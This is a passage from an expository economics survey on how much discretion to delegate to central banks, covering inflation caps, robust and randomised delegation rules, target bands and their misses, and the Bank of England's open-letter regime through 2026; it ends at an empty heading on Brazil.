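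All these results concern a single decision, such as one interest rate. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent who makes two decisions and wants too much of both. If the bias in each is at least half the range of possible states, separate caps would leave the agent no discretion. A joint budget does better because the agent can still decide how to divide it. With smaller biases, the best set of permitted decisions is more complicated than a simple budget or a pair of caps. A central bank that sets interest rates and also buys bonds is closer to this case than to Holmström's.

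### A cap on inflation

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) applied this approach to central banks. In its model, the central bank has the same goals as the public, but only the bank sees the state of the economy, which determines the best inflation rate. For example, people may have different views or information about the right rate, and only the bank sees the overall picture. The bank's bias comes entirely from time inconsistency, which here means the temptation to create surprise inflation.

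Adding the state θ to Barro and Gordon's loss shows how close this is to Holmström's problem. The loss becomes

L = (π − θ)²/2 − b(π − πᵉ),

where θ is now the best inflation rate for the current state. The bank now chooses π = θ + b. The public is right on average about inflation, so the second term averages zero. That leaves half the squared distance between π and θ, and the government faces the worked example with a bias of b.

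A central bank decides many times, though, so the government could use more elaborate rules. It could allow high inflation this year on condition that the bank has less freedom next year. A bank that did not really need high inflation would then have a reason not to claim that it did. But this punishment also hurts the public, since a bank with less freedom responds worse to next year's shocks. Athey and colleagues show that, under a regularity condition on how likely the different states are, such punishments do more harm than good. The best rule therefore does not depend on the past, which reduces the problem to a single period, and the solution is a legal cap on inflation.

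In their model the cap also changes what people expect, an effect that is missing from Holmström's problem. In their benchmark example, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4%, and that people would like unemployment to be one point below its natural rate. The loss is

L = ½[(1 + πᵉ − π)² + (π − θ)²],

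and the bank's preferred choice is

π = (1 + πᵉ + θ)/2.

The bank therefore chooses more inflation when people expect more. With full freedom, inflation averages 3%, although 2% would be best on average. The best cap is about 2.4%, and it binds in roughly three-fifths of states. Because people know the highest rates can no longer occur, expected inflation drops to about 2.2%. The bank then chooses lower inflation even in states where the cap does not bind. In the lowest state, for example, inflation falls from 2% to 1.6%.

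| Arrangement | Expected inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | 3.0% | 1.33 |
| Inflation fixed at 2% | 2.0% | 1.17 |
| Cap at about 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| Ideal policy, if everyone could see the state and the bank could commit | 2.0% | 0.83 |

The cap recovers about 60% of the gap between full freedom and the ideal policy. Fixing inflation recovers a third.

The bank should have less discretion as the temptation grows relative to the importance of what it privately knows. If people would like unemployment to be two points below its natural rate, the best cap in this example is 2%. Even when zero inflation would be ideal, the bank wants 2%, so it always chooses the cap and has no real discretion. The same happens if the temptation stays at one point but the state matters less, with θ ranging only from 1% to 3%. Athey and colleagues find more generally that the bank should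 have no discretion when the time inconsistency problem is severe and its private information is unimportant.

A fixed inflation rate and full freedom are thus two ends of one scale. The best point between them depends on how strongly the bank is tempted to inflate and how valuable its information is, both of which are hard to measure. The model also assumes that the bank can set inflation exactly, which no real central bank can do.

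### When today's prices depend on tomorrow's policy

Athey and colleagues assume that only expectations of current inflation matter. Most models that central banks now use assume that firms also look ahead, because the prices they set today will last for a while. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2018), in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, therefore use the equation

inflation now = κ × output gap + β × expected inflation next period,

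where κ is the effect of output on inflation, as before, and β is slightly below 1.

The bank in this model has private information and no wish to push unemployment below its natural rate, but it still has trouble keeping promises. When economic conditions justify high inflation now, the bank can promise high inflation next period as well. Firms then raise their prices at once, so the bank needs less of an output boom to get the inflation it wants. By the next period, the bank has already had this benefit and would rather return inflation to normal.

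The best rule is still an interval in each period, but its limits move. The bank announces the average inflation it promises for the next period, and this promise determines that period's limits. If it promises above-normal inflation, it faces a minimum, which stops it from delivering too little, and if it promises below-normal inflation, it faces a maximum. If it promises normal inflation, it needs no limits, since it would keep that promise anyway. The further the promise is from normal, the less discretion the bank has. An extreme promise leaves it none for a time, but it always regains some.

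In the main version of Waki and colleagues' model, a fixed band that extends equally far above and below normal inflation does harm. It leaves average expected inflation unchanged, so it doesn't make the bank's promises more believable, and it stops the bank from responding fully to large shocks. The best fixed band is therefore so wide that it never binds. This is consistent with Athey and colleagues' cap because the two banks face different temptations. Athey and colleagues' bank always wants too much inflation, so it needs a permanent upper limit. The bank in Waki and colleagues' main model is tempted to break its promises in both directions, so its limits need to change with those promises. When Waki and colleagues add an inflation bias to their model, the best upper limit becomes tighter.

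In 2020 the Fed promised to make up for past shortfalls in inflation. In Waki and colleagues' model, such a promise calls for a temporary lower limit on inflation, which the Fed did not have.

### When nobody knows how likely each state is

So far, the principal has known the probability of every state. It needed these probabilities to find the best cap, because the cap has to match the average of the states in which it binds. Two papers from 2026 cover what the principal should do when it doesn't know them.

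*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the principal knows only the range of possible states and judges each rule by its expected loss in the worst state. With a bias of μ, no fixed set of permitted actions can guarantee a loss below the smaller of μ² and 1/4. Full freedom guarantees μ² and a fixed action of 0.5 guarantees 1/4, so a compromise between them gains nothing by this standard.

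If the agent's choice is to depend on the state at all, the permitted set must contain actions that the agent might want. When one of these is exactly what the agent wants, the principal suffers the full bias. He and colleagues show that the only other possibility is worse. In the worked example with a bias of 0.3, the cap of 0.7 has a worst-case loss of 0.09, the same as full freedom.

A cap can still be worth imposing despite this result. The cap of 0.7 never does worse than full freedom, and it does better whenever the state is above 0.4 and below 1. A principal who knows the bias and the highest possible state can therefore impose it safely without knowing any probabilities. Those gains don't count under the worst-case standard because it depends only on the outcome in the worst state.

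Choosing the permitted set by lottery can improve on the guarantee. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 0.5, where the best fixed rule guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 0.25. With probability one third, the principal permits just the action 0.25, and otherwise it permits anything from 0.5 to 1. Because the single action does well in low states and the range does well in high ones, the expected loss never exceeds 0.1875 in any state.

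The best lottery has a more elaborate form. It always permits a low default action,

a₀ = μ(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/μ)),

and it always forbids the actions just above the default. Above this gap it sometimes permits a further range with random limits. In low states the agent stays at the default because the nearest alternative is too high. In higher states it is willing to jump the gap. The guaranteed loss is a₀², which is about 0.166 for a bias of 0.5 and 0.081 for a bias of 0.3. With a bias of 0.1 the improvement over full freedom is negligible. The same lottery remains the best one if the principal knows only the largest possible bias.

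In Jia's model, the principal knows the average state as well as the range. The best rule is then a random cap, with no gap, as long as the average state is larger than the bias. If the average is 0.5 and the bias is 0.3, as in the worked example, then half the time the principal sets the cap at 1, and otherwise draws it from between 0.5 and 1. The principal tells the agent the cap before the agent chooses.

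| What the principal knows (bias 0.3) | Loss measured as | Full freedom | Best fixed limits | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states from 0 to 1 are equally likely | Average | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| The range is 0 to 1 and the average is 0.5 | Worst case | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| The range is 0 to 1 | Worst case | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.081 |

Knowing the average restores little of the advantage of a fixed cap but makes the lottery noticeably better. Jia also solves the problem for averages below the bias, where a random cap alone is not enough. The least favourable average is one of these, and for it Jia obtains the same guarantee as He and colleagues.

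Jia concedes that legal caps are rarely set by lottery, and suggests that tiered approvals or supplementary allowances could work similarly. He and colleagues describe a version with an approval stage, in which the principal announces the lowest action above the default that it might permit, and the agent decides whether to apply. The principal then approves some applications at random, and an approved agent chooses freely within a range. Firms that fund large projects in stages do something similar, though they base approval on the project's merits.

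Setting the cap by lottery looks unattractive for a central bank. People who did not know next year's cap would find it harder to predict inflation, and neither paper models a public that forms expectations. Governments also have decades of data on inflation and output, so they rarely know as little as the principal in these models. The results matter more for decisions with a short record, where any estimate of how often extreme cases occur would be little more than a guess.

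## Target bands: how wide, around what, and with what effect

Governments that adopted inflation targeting published bands, which have a floor as well as a ceiling, rather than imposing the legal cap that Athey and colleagues' model supports. Mishkin wrote in 2006 that inflation targeters had stressed that the floor should bind as firmly as the ceiling. A central bank that took only the ceiling seriously could keep inflation down by holding the economy in a slump.

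### Ranges, tolerance bands and triggers

The word "band" is used for three arrangements. With a target range, the whole range is the objective, so inflation of 1.2% meets a target of 1–3% as fully as 2% does. With a tolerance band, the bank aims for a point, and the band around it shows how far the bank expects inflation to stray or how much deviation it will accept. With a trigger, leaving the band only creates a duty. The British remit sets a target of 2% "at all times" (quoted in Edey and Stone), and the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below it (Bank of England 2020). Inflation of 2.9% therefore misses the target but does not require a letter.

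Newspapers have read the trigger as a tolerance band. When Mervyn King wrote one of his letters, The Independent called the overshoot "double the acceptable leeway", though the remit allows no leeway. Economists also find the categories hard to separate. In *Point Targets, Tolerance Bands, or Target Ranges?*, Ehrmann (2021) counts New Zealand's target as a range but concedes that a range with an emphasis on its midpoint may differ little from a point with a tolerance band.

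| Economy | Target, and when it took effect | Kind of band | When inflation crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1–3% (2002), with a focus on 2% (2012) | Target range | The bank explains the miss in its regular policy statement |
| Australia | 2–3% (1993), aiming for the midpoint (2023) | Target range | No letter or other fixed consequence |
| Canada | 2%, within 1–3% (current agreement runs to the end of 2026) | Tolerance band | No letter, and the bank goes on aiming for 2% |
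| Sweden | 2%, within 1–3% (2017) | Tolerance band | Nothing, since the band only illustrates normal variation |
| Brazil | 3%, within 1.5–4.5% (2025) | Tolerance band | An open letter after six consecutive months outside |
| United Kingdom | 2% (2003) | Trigger one point either side | An open letter |
| Euro area | 2% (2021) | None | No limit to cross |

The figures 1% and 3% have different effects in New Zealand, Canada, Sweden and Britain. In Canada they have little influence on the interest rate. A governor of the Bank of Canada told a parliamentary committee that the bank decides whether to act by looking at its forecast for two years ahead, which was then within 0.1 points of 2% (openparliament.ca). Brazil's six-month condition allows for a brief spike in food or fuel prices. Australia's range once applied "on average, over the cycle", a much looser requirement than Britain's. Edey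 and Stone suggest that this wording made the target more flexible but no less transparent, though some people took it as a sign that the Australian bank was hiding its objectives.

Most of these targets centre on a number near 2%, although stable prices would seem to mean zero inflation. Austria's central bank explains the reasons for the euro area in *The Eurosystem's price stability objective*. Some inflation leaves room to cut interest rates in a slump before prices start to fall. It also lets real wages fall when employers cannot cut pay outright, and helps prices in one euro country adjust relative to those in another. Official statistics may also overstate inflation, so a measured rate of zero could mean that prices are falling.

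Countries have changed both the centre and the width of their inflation targets. New Zealand began with 3–5% for the end of 1990, moved down to 0–2%, widened this to 0–3% in 1996 and raised the floor to 1% in 2002. Britain had a range of 1–4% from 1992 and replaced it with a point target of 2.5% in 1997. The European Central Bank at first defined price stability as inflation below 2%. It later chose a symmetric point target instead of a range, as *The ECB's New Monetary Policy Strategy* describes. In Ehrmann's sample of 20 economies, the median width was two percentage points from floor to ceiling for both tolerance bands and target ranges.

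### How often luck alone breaks a band

In Holmström's delegation problem, the principal limits something the agent chooses. A central bank chooses its interest rate, but the target band applies to inflation, which a year or two later also depends on energy prices, harvests and the exchange rate. Inflation will therefore sometimes leave the band even when the bank does exactly what its government wants, and may stay inside it when the bank does not.

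Simple arithmetic shows how often this happens. Suppose that inflation is normally distributed around the target with a standard deviation of σ percentage points.

| σ | More than 0.5 points away | More than 1 point away | More than 1.5 points away | Half-width that allows one miss in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 62% | 32% | 13% | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 68% | 40% | 21% | 2.0 |
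| 1.9 | 79% | 60% | 43% | 3.1 |

The three middle columns correspond to Australia's range, Britain's trigger and Brazil's band. If σ is 1.2, a British governor who makes no mistakes should still expect inflation to be outside the limits 40% of the time.

A single breach is also weak evidence against the bank. With σ at 1.2, inflation will be above 3% about 20% of the time if the bank aims for 2%, and half of the time if it secretly aims for 3%. One reading above 3% is therefore about two and a half times as likely in the second case, which is enough to justify asking questions but not enough to conclude that the bank is ignoring its target.

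Charles Bean, an economist who later joined the Bank, estimated in 1998 that inflation would be more than one point from target, and so set off Britain's new trigger, 40% to 60% of the time. That implies a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.9 points. *The New UK Monetary Arrangements* (Bean, 1998) criticised the remit for not specifying how quickly the Bank must correct a miss, and warned that the Bank might steady inflation while causing large swings in output.

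Yet the first breach came only after ten years, in March 2007. Because inflation changes little from one month to the next, the decade is better treated as ten separate draws than as 120 monthly ones. Even then, a 40% chance of a breach each year gives less than a 1% chance of ten years without one. With σ at 0.5, that chance would have been 63%. British inflation was evidently much steadier in that decade than Bean expected. The reason may have been better policy or unusually small shocks, and we can't tell which from the absence of breaches.

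Bean's figure looks better against a longer record and more countries. Ehrmann found that in 48% of his observations, inflation had been outside the band, or more than one percentage point from a point target, for at least six of the previous twelve months. He had already excluded the early years when countries were still bringing inflation down. If every band were one percentage point either side of the target, that would correspond to a σ of about 1.4. The present energy shock has put Britain outside its limits again. A government that judged the trigger by its first decade would have thought it almost redundant.

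A targeting regime can survive frequent misses. Before inflation targeting, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, published target ranges for the growth of the money supply. Mishkin reports that it missed them about half the time, often because it was also paying attention to output and the exchange rate. It still kept inflation low, which he credits to its habit of explaining the misses and later reversing the overshoots. However, the ranges were for money growth rather than inflation, so the public could see that the bank was meeting the goal it cared about.

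A central bank's forecasts can help show whether it missed its target through bad luck or by choice. In November 2019 the Reserve Bank of Australia forecast that inflation would stay below its 2–3% range throughout the forecast period, and it left interest rates unchanged. The Centre for Independent Studies (2022), an Australian think tank, points out that by then inflation had been too low for years and unemployment too high. Surprises cannot explain a miss that the bank predicted and did nothing to prevent. The bank may have had reasons. Eslake's *Why the Reserve Bank should resist calls to alter its inflation range* stresses that Australia's target allowed the bank to accept misses it thought temporary, but a miss lasting more than five years is hard to describe that way. Forecasts are imperfect evidence because the bank writes them, and a bank that expected to be judged by them would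 have a reason to predict a return to target.

### Limiting the action or limiting the outcome

If outcomes are so noisy, a government might do better to limit the central bank's choice of interest rate directly. Halac and Yared (2018), in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, work out when it should. The government punishes the bank for the interest rate it sets under an instrument-based rule, and for the inflation that follows under a target-based rule. As in the delegation models above, the government cannot pay the bank. It can punish the bank, for instance by dismissing the governor, but this also hurts the government.

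In their model, inflation measured from the target is

π = a − θ,

where a is the amount of stimulus the bank chooses and θ is the slack in the economy. More slack calls for more stimulus. The public wants π to be zero, and the bank wants it to be α, which is positive. Before acting, the bank privately receives one of two equally likely forecasts of θ. The errors in these forecasts have a standard deviation of e.

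Halac and Yared assume that the bias α is at least twice the standard deviation of θ. With a bias this large, the best limit on the action requires the bank to always provide the amount of stimulus that is right on average. The cap in the earlier worked example also left no choice once the bias was large enough. The public loses half the square of any miss, so its average loss under this rule is half the variance of θ, however good the bank's forecasts are.

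The best limit on the outcome is a threshold t for inflation, with the harshest available punishment for exceeding it. If the punishment costs each side C, the bank aims for inflation of k, where

α − k = (C/e) φ((t − k)/e),

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The left side is what the bank gains from slightly more inflation, and the right side is what it loses through the higher risk of punishment. The public's expected loss is

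(k² + e²)/2 + C × (probability that inflation exceeds t).

In this illustration, the standard deviation of θ is one point and the bank wants inflation two points above target. The punishment is as bad for each side as missing its preferred inflation rate by five points, so C is 12.5. The principal chooses the threshold that minimises its loss.

| Forecast error e | Share of the variance the bank foresees | Best threshold, above target | Inflation the bank aims for, above target | Chance of punishment | Loss with the limit on inflation | Loss with the limit on the action |
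|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.54 | 0.09 | 1.2% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 2.5% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.41 | 0.33 | 3.6% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The two rules do equally well when e is about 0.47, so the bank must foresee at least 78% of the variance in θ before it makes sense to judge it by inflation. Poor forecasts hurt the target-based rule because they cause misses and also weaken the bank's incentive to aim lower. When inflation is mostly luck, aiming a little lower does little to reduce the risk of punishment.

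Halac and Yared prove that such a cutoff always exists, and that a target-based rule becomes more attractive as the punishment gets harsher and the bias gets smaller. In the illustration, raising C to 20 moves the cutoff only from 0.47 to 0.49. If C stays at 20 but the bank wants inflation three points above target instead of two, the cutoff drops to 0.36.

Pierre Yared concludes in the Columbia Business School interview *The Fed and Interest Rates* that inflation targets work least well for the central banks that most need a constraint. He argues that a credible bank free of political pressure should have an inflation target, because it can then fit its policy to conditions and will rarely be far off. A bank that politicians can sway does better with a limit on its policy instrument, such as a fixed exchange rate. He suggests that this may be why some emerging economies still fix their exchange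 rates.

The principal would also find the threshold hard to enforce. In the model, the principal knows exactly how the bank will behave, so it knows that any breach is due to bad luck. It must punish the bank anyway, even though doing so also hurts the principal, because otherwise the bank would aim for higher inflation next time. This is the time inconsistency problem again, but now the government is tempted to break its word. Few real governments would dismiss a governor they believed to be blameless. New Zealand's law allowed dismissal for poor performance, but a breach of a typical band leads at most to a letter. An inflation band therefore gives the bank a much weaker incentive than the model's threshold, unless the bank strongly wants to avoid the embarrassment of a public miss.

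A hybrid rule beats both simple ones. It lets the bank provide stimulus freely up to one limit and never beyond a second, higher one. Between the two limits, the bank is punished unless inflation turns out to be low enough. A central bank could, for example, follow Taylor's formula but be free to depart from it as long as inflation stays near the target. After the financial crisis, the Fed's interest rate was far from the formula, and some policymakers defended the departure because inflation remained close to 2%. Halac and Yared (2022), the published version of the paper, reaches the same conclusions about all three rules.

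The 2018 model leaves out the public's expectations, which a published target is partly meant to steer. *Managing Expectations* considers whether a central bank should promise a particular interest rate or the outcome it wants, when people reason imperfectly about how everyone else will react. Promising the outcome works better only if each person's best decision depends strongly enough on what others do.

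### Inside the band and at its edge

Critics often object that bands encourage the bank to relax inside them and overreact at the edge. Athanasios Orphanides and Volker Wieland showed in 2000 how this could be rational. If the bank's loss is close to zero anywhere inside the band and grows with the square of the distance outside it, the bank should respond weakly at 2.9% and much more strongly once inflation is clearly above a 3% ceiling. The same pattern can arise if inflation responds to output only when output is far from normal. Public debate may well dwell on the difference between 2.9% and 3.1%, even though the public has no reason to care so much about it. Castelnuovo, Nicoletti-Altimari and Rodríguez-Palenzuela (2003), in *Definition of Price Stability, Range and Point Inflation Targets*, call this the problem of "hard edges".

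Responding weakly to inflation inside the band is dangerous in itself. Ehrmann cites work by Hervé Le Bihan and co-authors on the Taylor principle, which requires the bank to raise its interest rate by more than any rise in inflation. They find that inflation settles on a single path only if the principle holds inside the band as well as outside it. A bank that responds less to inflation inside the band has to respond far more outside it to compensate.

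A range also leaves the public less sure where inflation is heading. If a credible bank has a point target, people know where it wants inflation to be in two years. If the target is 1–3%, a path that ends at 1.3% and one that ends at 2.7% both comply. New Zealand's experience suggests that inflation can drift within a range even when the bank has promised to aim for the middle. Graeme Wheeler became governor in 2012 under an agreement to keep future inflation near 2%. *Tightening conditions impede inflation getting back to target*, a post on the blog Croaking Cassandra, found that inflation reached 2% in only one of the next 20 quarters, and that the bank's preferred measure of core inflation never came close. But inflation was weak in many countries during this period, including some with point targets.

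Supporters of ranges see the same freedom as an advantage. A range gives the bank room to protect output after a supply shock and can accommodate slow changes in the best rate of inflation. By publishing one, the bank also admits that it cannot control inflation precisely. A range may even be the only kind of target a bank can announce honestly. Jeremy Stein argued in 1989 that a bank with an incentive to mislead people about its plans cannot make a precise announcement believable, but has less to gain by lying when the announcement is vague.

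The most developed case for target ranges comes from a 2008 study by Mishkin and Niklas Westelius, which used a version of Barro and Gordon's model in which political pressure causes the inflation bias. Economists already had two theoretical cures for the bias, Rogoff's conservative banker and a contract that cuts the central banker's reward as inflation rises. Few governments would want to write such a contract, but Mishkin and Westelius showed that a range with a penalty for leaving it achieves much of the same benefit. Higher inflation raises the chance of crossing the ceiling, so the bank faces something like a tax on inflation but can still respond to shocks.

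In their model, the right range depends on the shocks the economy faces. In the illustration above, the best threshold likewise rises from 0.54 to 1.41 points above target as forecasts get worse. Widening a band reduces misses but makes it a weaker guide to expectations. The case for ranges therefore depends partly on choosing the width well, and Bean's experience shows that it is hard to predict how often a given width will bind.

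### Whether points or ranges anchor expectations better

In theory, then, a range might loosen expectations because it gives the bank more freedom, or steady them because the bank misses it less often and keeps its credibility. Castelnuovo and colleagues were among the first to look at the data. Using surveys of long-term inflation expectations in 15 industrial countries from the early 1990s, they examined how much expectations moved and whether they followed revisions to short-term forecasts. Expectations were well anchored everywhere except Japan, with no visible difference between point targets and ranges. They were as well anchored in the United States, which had no numerical target at the time, as in the best of the other countries.

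Ehrmann's data include more countries and more misses. They cover ten advanced and ten emerging economies, from three years before each adopted inflation targeting until February 2020. He measured how much professional forecasters changed their inflation forecasts for the next calendar year when current inflation changed. If expectations were perfectly anchored, these forecasts would not change.

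| Type of target | Change in next year's forecast for each extra point of current inflation |
|---|---|
| Target range | 0.22 |
| Tolerance band around a point | 0.41 |
| Point alone | 0.45 |

Before inflation targeting, the average response was 0.64. Ranges had an advantage mainly in periods when inflation had strayed from target. In advanced economies with only a point target, forecasts became about 65% more sensitive to current inflation after inflation had been more than one percentage point from target for at least half of the past year. With a range or a tolerance band, the sensitivity either fell or hardly changed.

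Countries choose their own targets, so some of this difference may reflect the countries rather than the ranges. Emerging economies that adopted ranges already had steadier expectations beforehand. This cannot explain the result for advanced economies, where the countries that later adopted ranges started with less steady expectations than the others and ended up with the steadiest. Ranges did worse on one test, in which forecasters in emerging economies disagreed with each other much more when inflation left a range than when it strayed from other kinds of target. A range seems to protect credibility while inflation stays inside it, but missing a range can do more damage than missing another kind of target.

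*Anchoring of Inflation Expectations* (Grosse-Steffen, 2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used forecasts for two to six years ahead in 29 countries between 2005 and 2020, and estimated what share of them lay within 0.1 points of the target or, for ranges, its midpoint. The average share was 15% for forecasts two years ahead and 27% for forecasts six years ahead. Compared with a pure range, the six-year share was about 90% higher with a point target and 60% higher with a hybrid, meaning a point with a band or a range with an emphasised centre. The difference between points and hybrids was not statistically significant.

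He also found that long periods of inflation above or below target pulled some forecasts towards the recent rate, and that a point target limited this effect most. Grosse-Steffen concludes that forecasters treat a pure range as a zone in which the bank is less active, which is consistent with the indifference objection.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. If a country has a range of 1–3% and its forecasters always predict 2.4%, whatever happens to current inflation, then its expectations are perfectly anchored by Ehrmann's test but not anchored at all by Grosse-Steffen's, since 2.4% is too far from the midpoint. Grosse-Steffen's test is a little unfair to central banks with a pure range, because a bank that is content with anything from 1% to 3% has not asked anyone to expect 2%. Grosse-Steffen attributes the different results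 to the different horizons, countries and tests, and regards the two papers as complementary.

Together, they suggest that a range makes short-term forecasts less volatile and that a central number pulls long-term forecasts towards it. A laboratory experiment by Camille Cornand and Cheick M'baye supports the claim about the central number, since participants' forecasts converged on the target faster when the experimenters announced a point than when they announced a range.

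A point target with a band around it looks like a reasonable compromise. In Grosse-Steffen's data it does about as well as a point alone. In Ehrmann's it is associated with the least disagreement among forecasters, though the table above shows only slightly less than with a point alone. Both studies end in the first half of 2020, so they can't show how the different kinds of target performed in the surge that began in 2021, when inflation in many countries went far above any of these bands. Much of their evidence from advanced economies concerns inflation that was too low.

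## The duty to explain a miss

When British inflation strays too far from 2%, the Governor of the Bank of England has to explain why in a public letter, but faces no fine or dismissal. Few inflation-targeting countries impose a harsher consequence, so the strength of the constraint depends partly on whether having to explain a miss in public changes what a central bank does.

### The British open letter

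The open letter dates from 1997, when the government gave the Bank control of interest rates. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* sets out the rule under the current remit, from October 2026. The trigger is inflation more than one percentage point from the target, so a rate of exactly 3.0% requires no letter. The letter should cover five matters:

- why inflation has left the target, and where it is likely to go next
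- what the Monetary Policy Committee is doing about it
- the period over which the committee thinks it right to bring inflation back
- how the committee has traded inflation against swings in output when deciding how far and how long inflation may stray
- how all this serves the government's objectives for monetary policy

The remit doesn't fix λ, but the government asks the committee to explain the trade-off it made in each case, under the fourth item, which was added to the list in 2013.

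The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the committee's next meeting. Until 2013 the Governor wrote almost as soon as the inflation figure came out. HM Treasury says the committee needs the extra time to consider the trade-offs and settle on a strategy. The wait can be long. According to HM Treasury (2022), inflation of 10.1% in July 2022 prompted a letter on 22 September. If inflation is still more than one point from target three months after a letter, the Governor must write again. The Chancellor replies, normally on the same day, and the government publishes the reply.

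Governors have written roughly forty letters since the first one in April 2007.

| Letters | Governor | Side of the target | Inflation at its furthest from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | King | Above | 3.1% |
| June 2008 to March 2009 | King | Above | 5.2% |
| February 2010 to February 2012 | King | Above | 5.2% |
| 2015 and 2016 | Carney | Below | −0.1% |
| February 2018 | Carney | Above | 3.1% |
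| June 2020 to March 2021 | Bailey | Below | 0.2% |
| September 2021 to March 2024 | Bailey | Above | 11.1% |
| June to December 2025 | Bailey | Above | 3.8% |
| April 2026 | Bailey | Above | 3.3% |
| September 2026 | Bailey | Above | 3.6% (October, the latest figure) |

After ten years without a letter, at least one appeared in 16 of the next 20 years. That is much closer to what Charles Bean predicted in 1998 than the first decade was. Some letters were about inflation that was too low. In HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2020), the Chancellor agreed with Andrew Bailey, the Governor, that cheap oil and a weak economy had helped push inflation down to 0.2%.

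Inflation of 3.5% in April 2025 led to a letter on 19 June (HM Treasury, 2025), and the three-month rule produced two more, on 18 September and 18 December. The letters then stopped because inflation had fallen to 3.0% by February 2026, and resumed after it rose to 3.3% in March.

### The letter of 30 April 2026

In his letter about the March figure, Bailey (2026) focused mostly on the war in the Middle East, which had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Petrol had risen from 130p a litre in February to around 157p in April, and diesel from 141p to 190p. Household gas and electricity bills had barely changed, since suppliers buy gas weeks or months ahead. Bailey expected them to rise significantly in July and October.

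Bailey put the direct contribution of energy prices to March inflation at 0.3 percentage points. Inflation was 1.3 points above target, so energy directly explained less than a quarter of the miss. Much of the rest came from services, where prices were rising by 4.5% a year. He called their contribution material but didn't put a number on it.

Bailey had been more exact the year before. In the September letter, Bailey (2025) attributed about one point of a 1.8-point overshoot to services and 0.4 points to food. In the December letter, Bailey (2025) attributed 0.3 points to food and about 0.4 to charges such as water bills and vehicle tax. The April letter contains a good deal about the war but less about the inflation that preceded it. In Bailey's defence, the committee had expected the older pressures to fade and inflation to be back at around 2% from April.

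The letter also covers how the war might further affect inflation. Energy is used to produce food and other goods, and Bank staff expected this indirect effect to add about a third of a percentage point to inflation by the third quarter. Much also depended on second-round effects. Bailey thought a weak economy would probably dampen these, but that they would be stronger if energy prices rose further or stayed high for longer. He mentioned three scenarios from the Bank's April report but gave no figures for them.

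The committee left Bank Rate at 3.75%, watched the situation and stood ready to act. As for the horizon, Bailey promised that inflation would return to 2% "in the medium term" but gave no date. He listed considerations that affect the horizon, such as how long the shock lasts and how quickly interest rates work, but did not explain what they implied in this case.

The letter is vaguest about the trade-off. It contains no forecast for output or unemployment, and Bailey did not estimate how much output or employment the committee would sacrifice to get inflation down sooner. The letter is consistent with a λ of 0.25 or a λ of 1. The Bank's longer reports contain more detail, and the remit allows the Governor to refer to them, but they don't give a value for λ either.

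The paragraphs on the target and the horizon are almost identical in the letters of September 2025, December 2025 and April 2026, although the circumstances differed. In September the main problems were food prices, water bills and labour costs, and the committee held Bank Rate at 4%. In December inflation was falling, and the committee cut the rate to 3.75%. In April the shock came from a war abroad. Because the committee used the same words for a hold and a cut, and for domestic and foreign shocks, readers can learn almost nothing from them about the choice it made.

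Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, replied the same day in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), supporting the committee's independence and thanking its members. She did not ask when inflation would be back at 2% or how many jobs would be lost in getting it there. Much of her letter describes the government's measures, including a freeze on rail fares and £150 off energy bills, which were forecast to take 0.4 points off inflation that year. She did not mention that Bank staff also expected the Budget to raise inflation later. In his December letter, Bailey had reported their estimate that it would lower inflation by about half a point in the second quarter of 2026 but raise it by 0.1 to 0.2 points in 2027 and 2028.

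### How the April letter held up

Bailey's short-term forecasts can be compared with later figures.

| Forecast of 30 April | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Inflation averages 3.1% in the second quarter | 2.8% in May and 2.6% in June |
| It averages 3.3% in the third quarter | 2.9% in July, 3.1% in August and 3.5% in September, an average of about 3.2% |
| It rises somewhat further in the fourth quarter | 3.6% in October |
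| Services inflation falls to 3.8% by September | About 3.7% |

The early summer figures in Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 2.6 pct in June* (2026) were well below the forecast. A ceasefire between the United States and Iran had brought oil prices down, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK inflation falls more than expected to 2.6 pct in June*. Fighting then resumed, and Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.1 pct in August* (2026) reports sharp rises in petrol and diesel prices. The later figures in the Office for National Statistics' *Consumer price inflation, UK* (2026) are close to what Bailey had forecast. He was partly lucky, because he could not have foreseen the ceasefire or its collapse. His services forecast is more impressive because it depended less on oil prices.

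The Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) records that Bailey wrote again in September, because the August figure had put inflation back above 3%. The committee again left Bank Rate at 3.75% that month. Andy Burnham had become prime minister on 20 July and appointed a new Chancellor, so Reeves, who had received Bailey's assurance in April, was no longer in the post to ask him about it.

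The committee raised the rate on 5 November, six months after the "ready to act" statement. Three of the nine members already wanted a rise in July, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026). In mid-October Bailey still saw little evidence of second-round effects, as reported in Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026).

The later rise does not prove that the April decision was wrong. The war lasted longer than many had hoped, and Bailey had warned that a longer shock would have larger effects. But the April letter makes the change of course easier to follow, because readers can see which assumption failed. Bailey had expected mild second-round effects because the economy was weak. In November, as quoted in Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026), the Bank reported that activity had been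 stronger than expected, and that this added to the risk of energy costs spreading to other prices.

### Brazil's six-month rule

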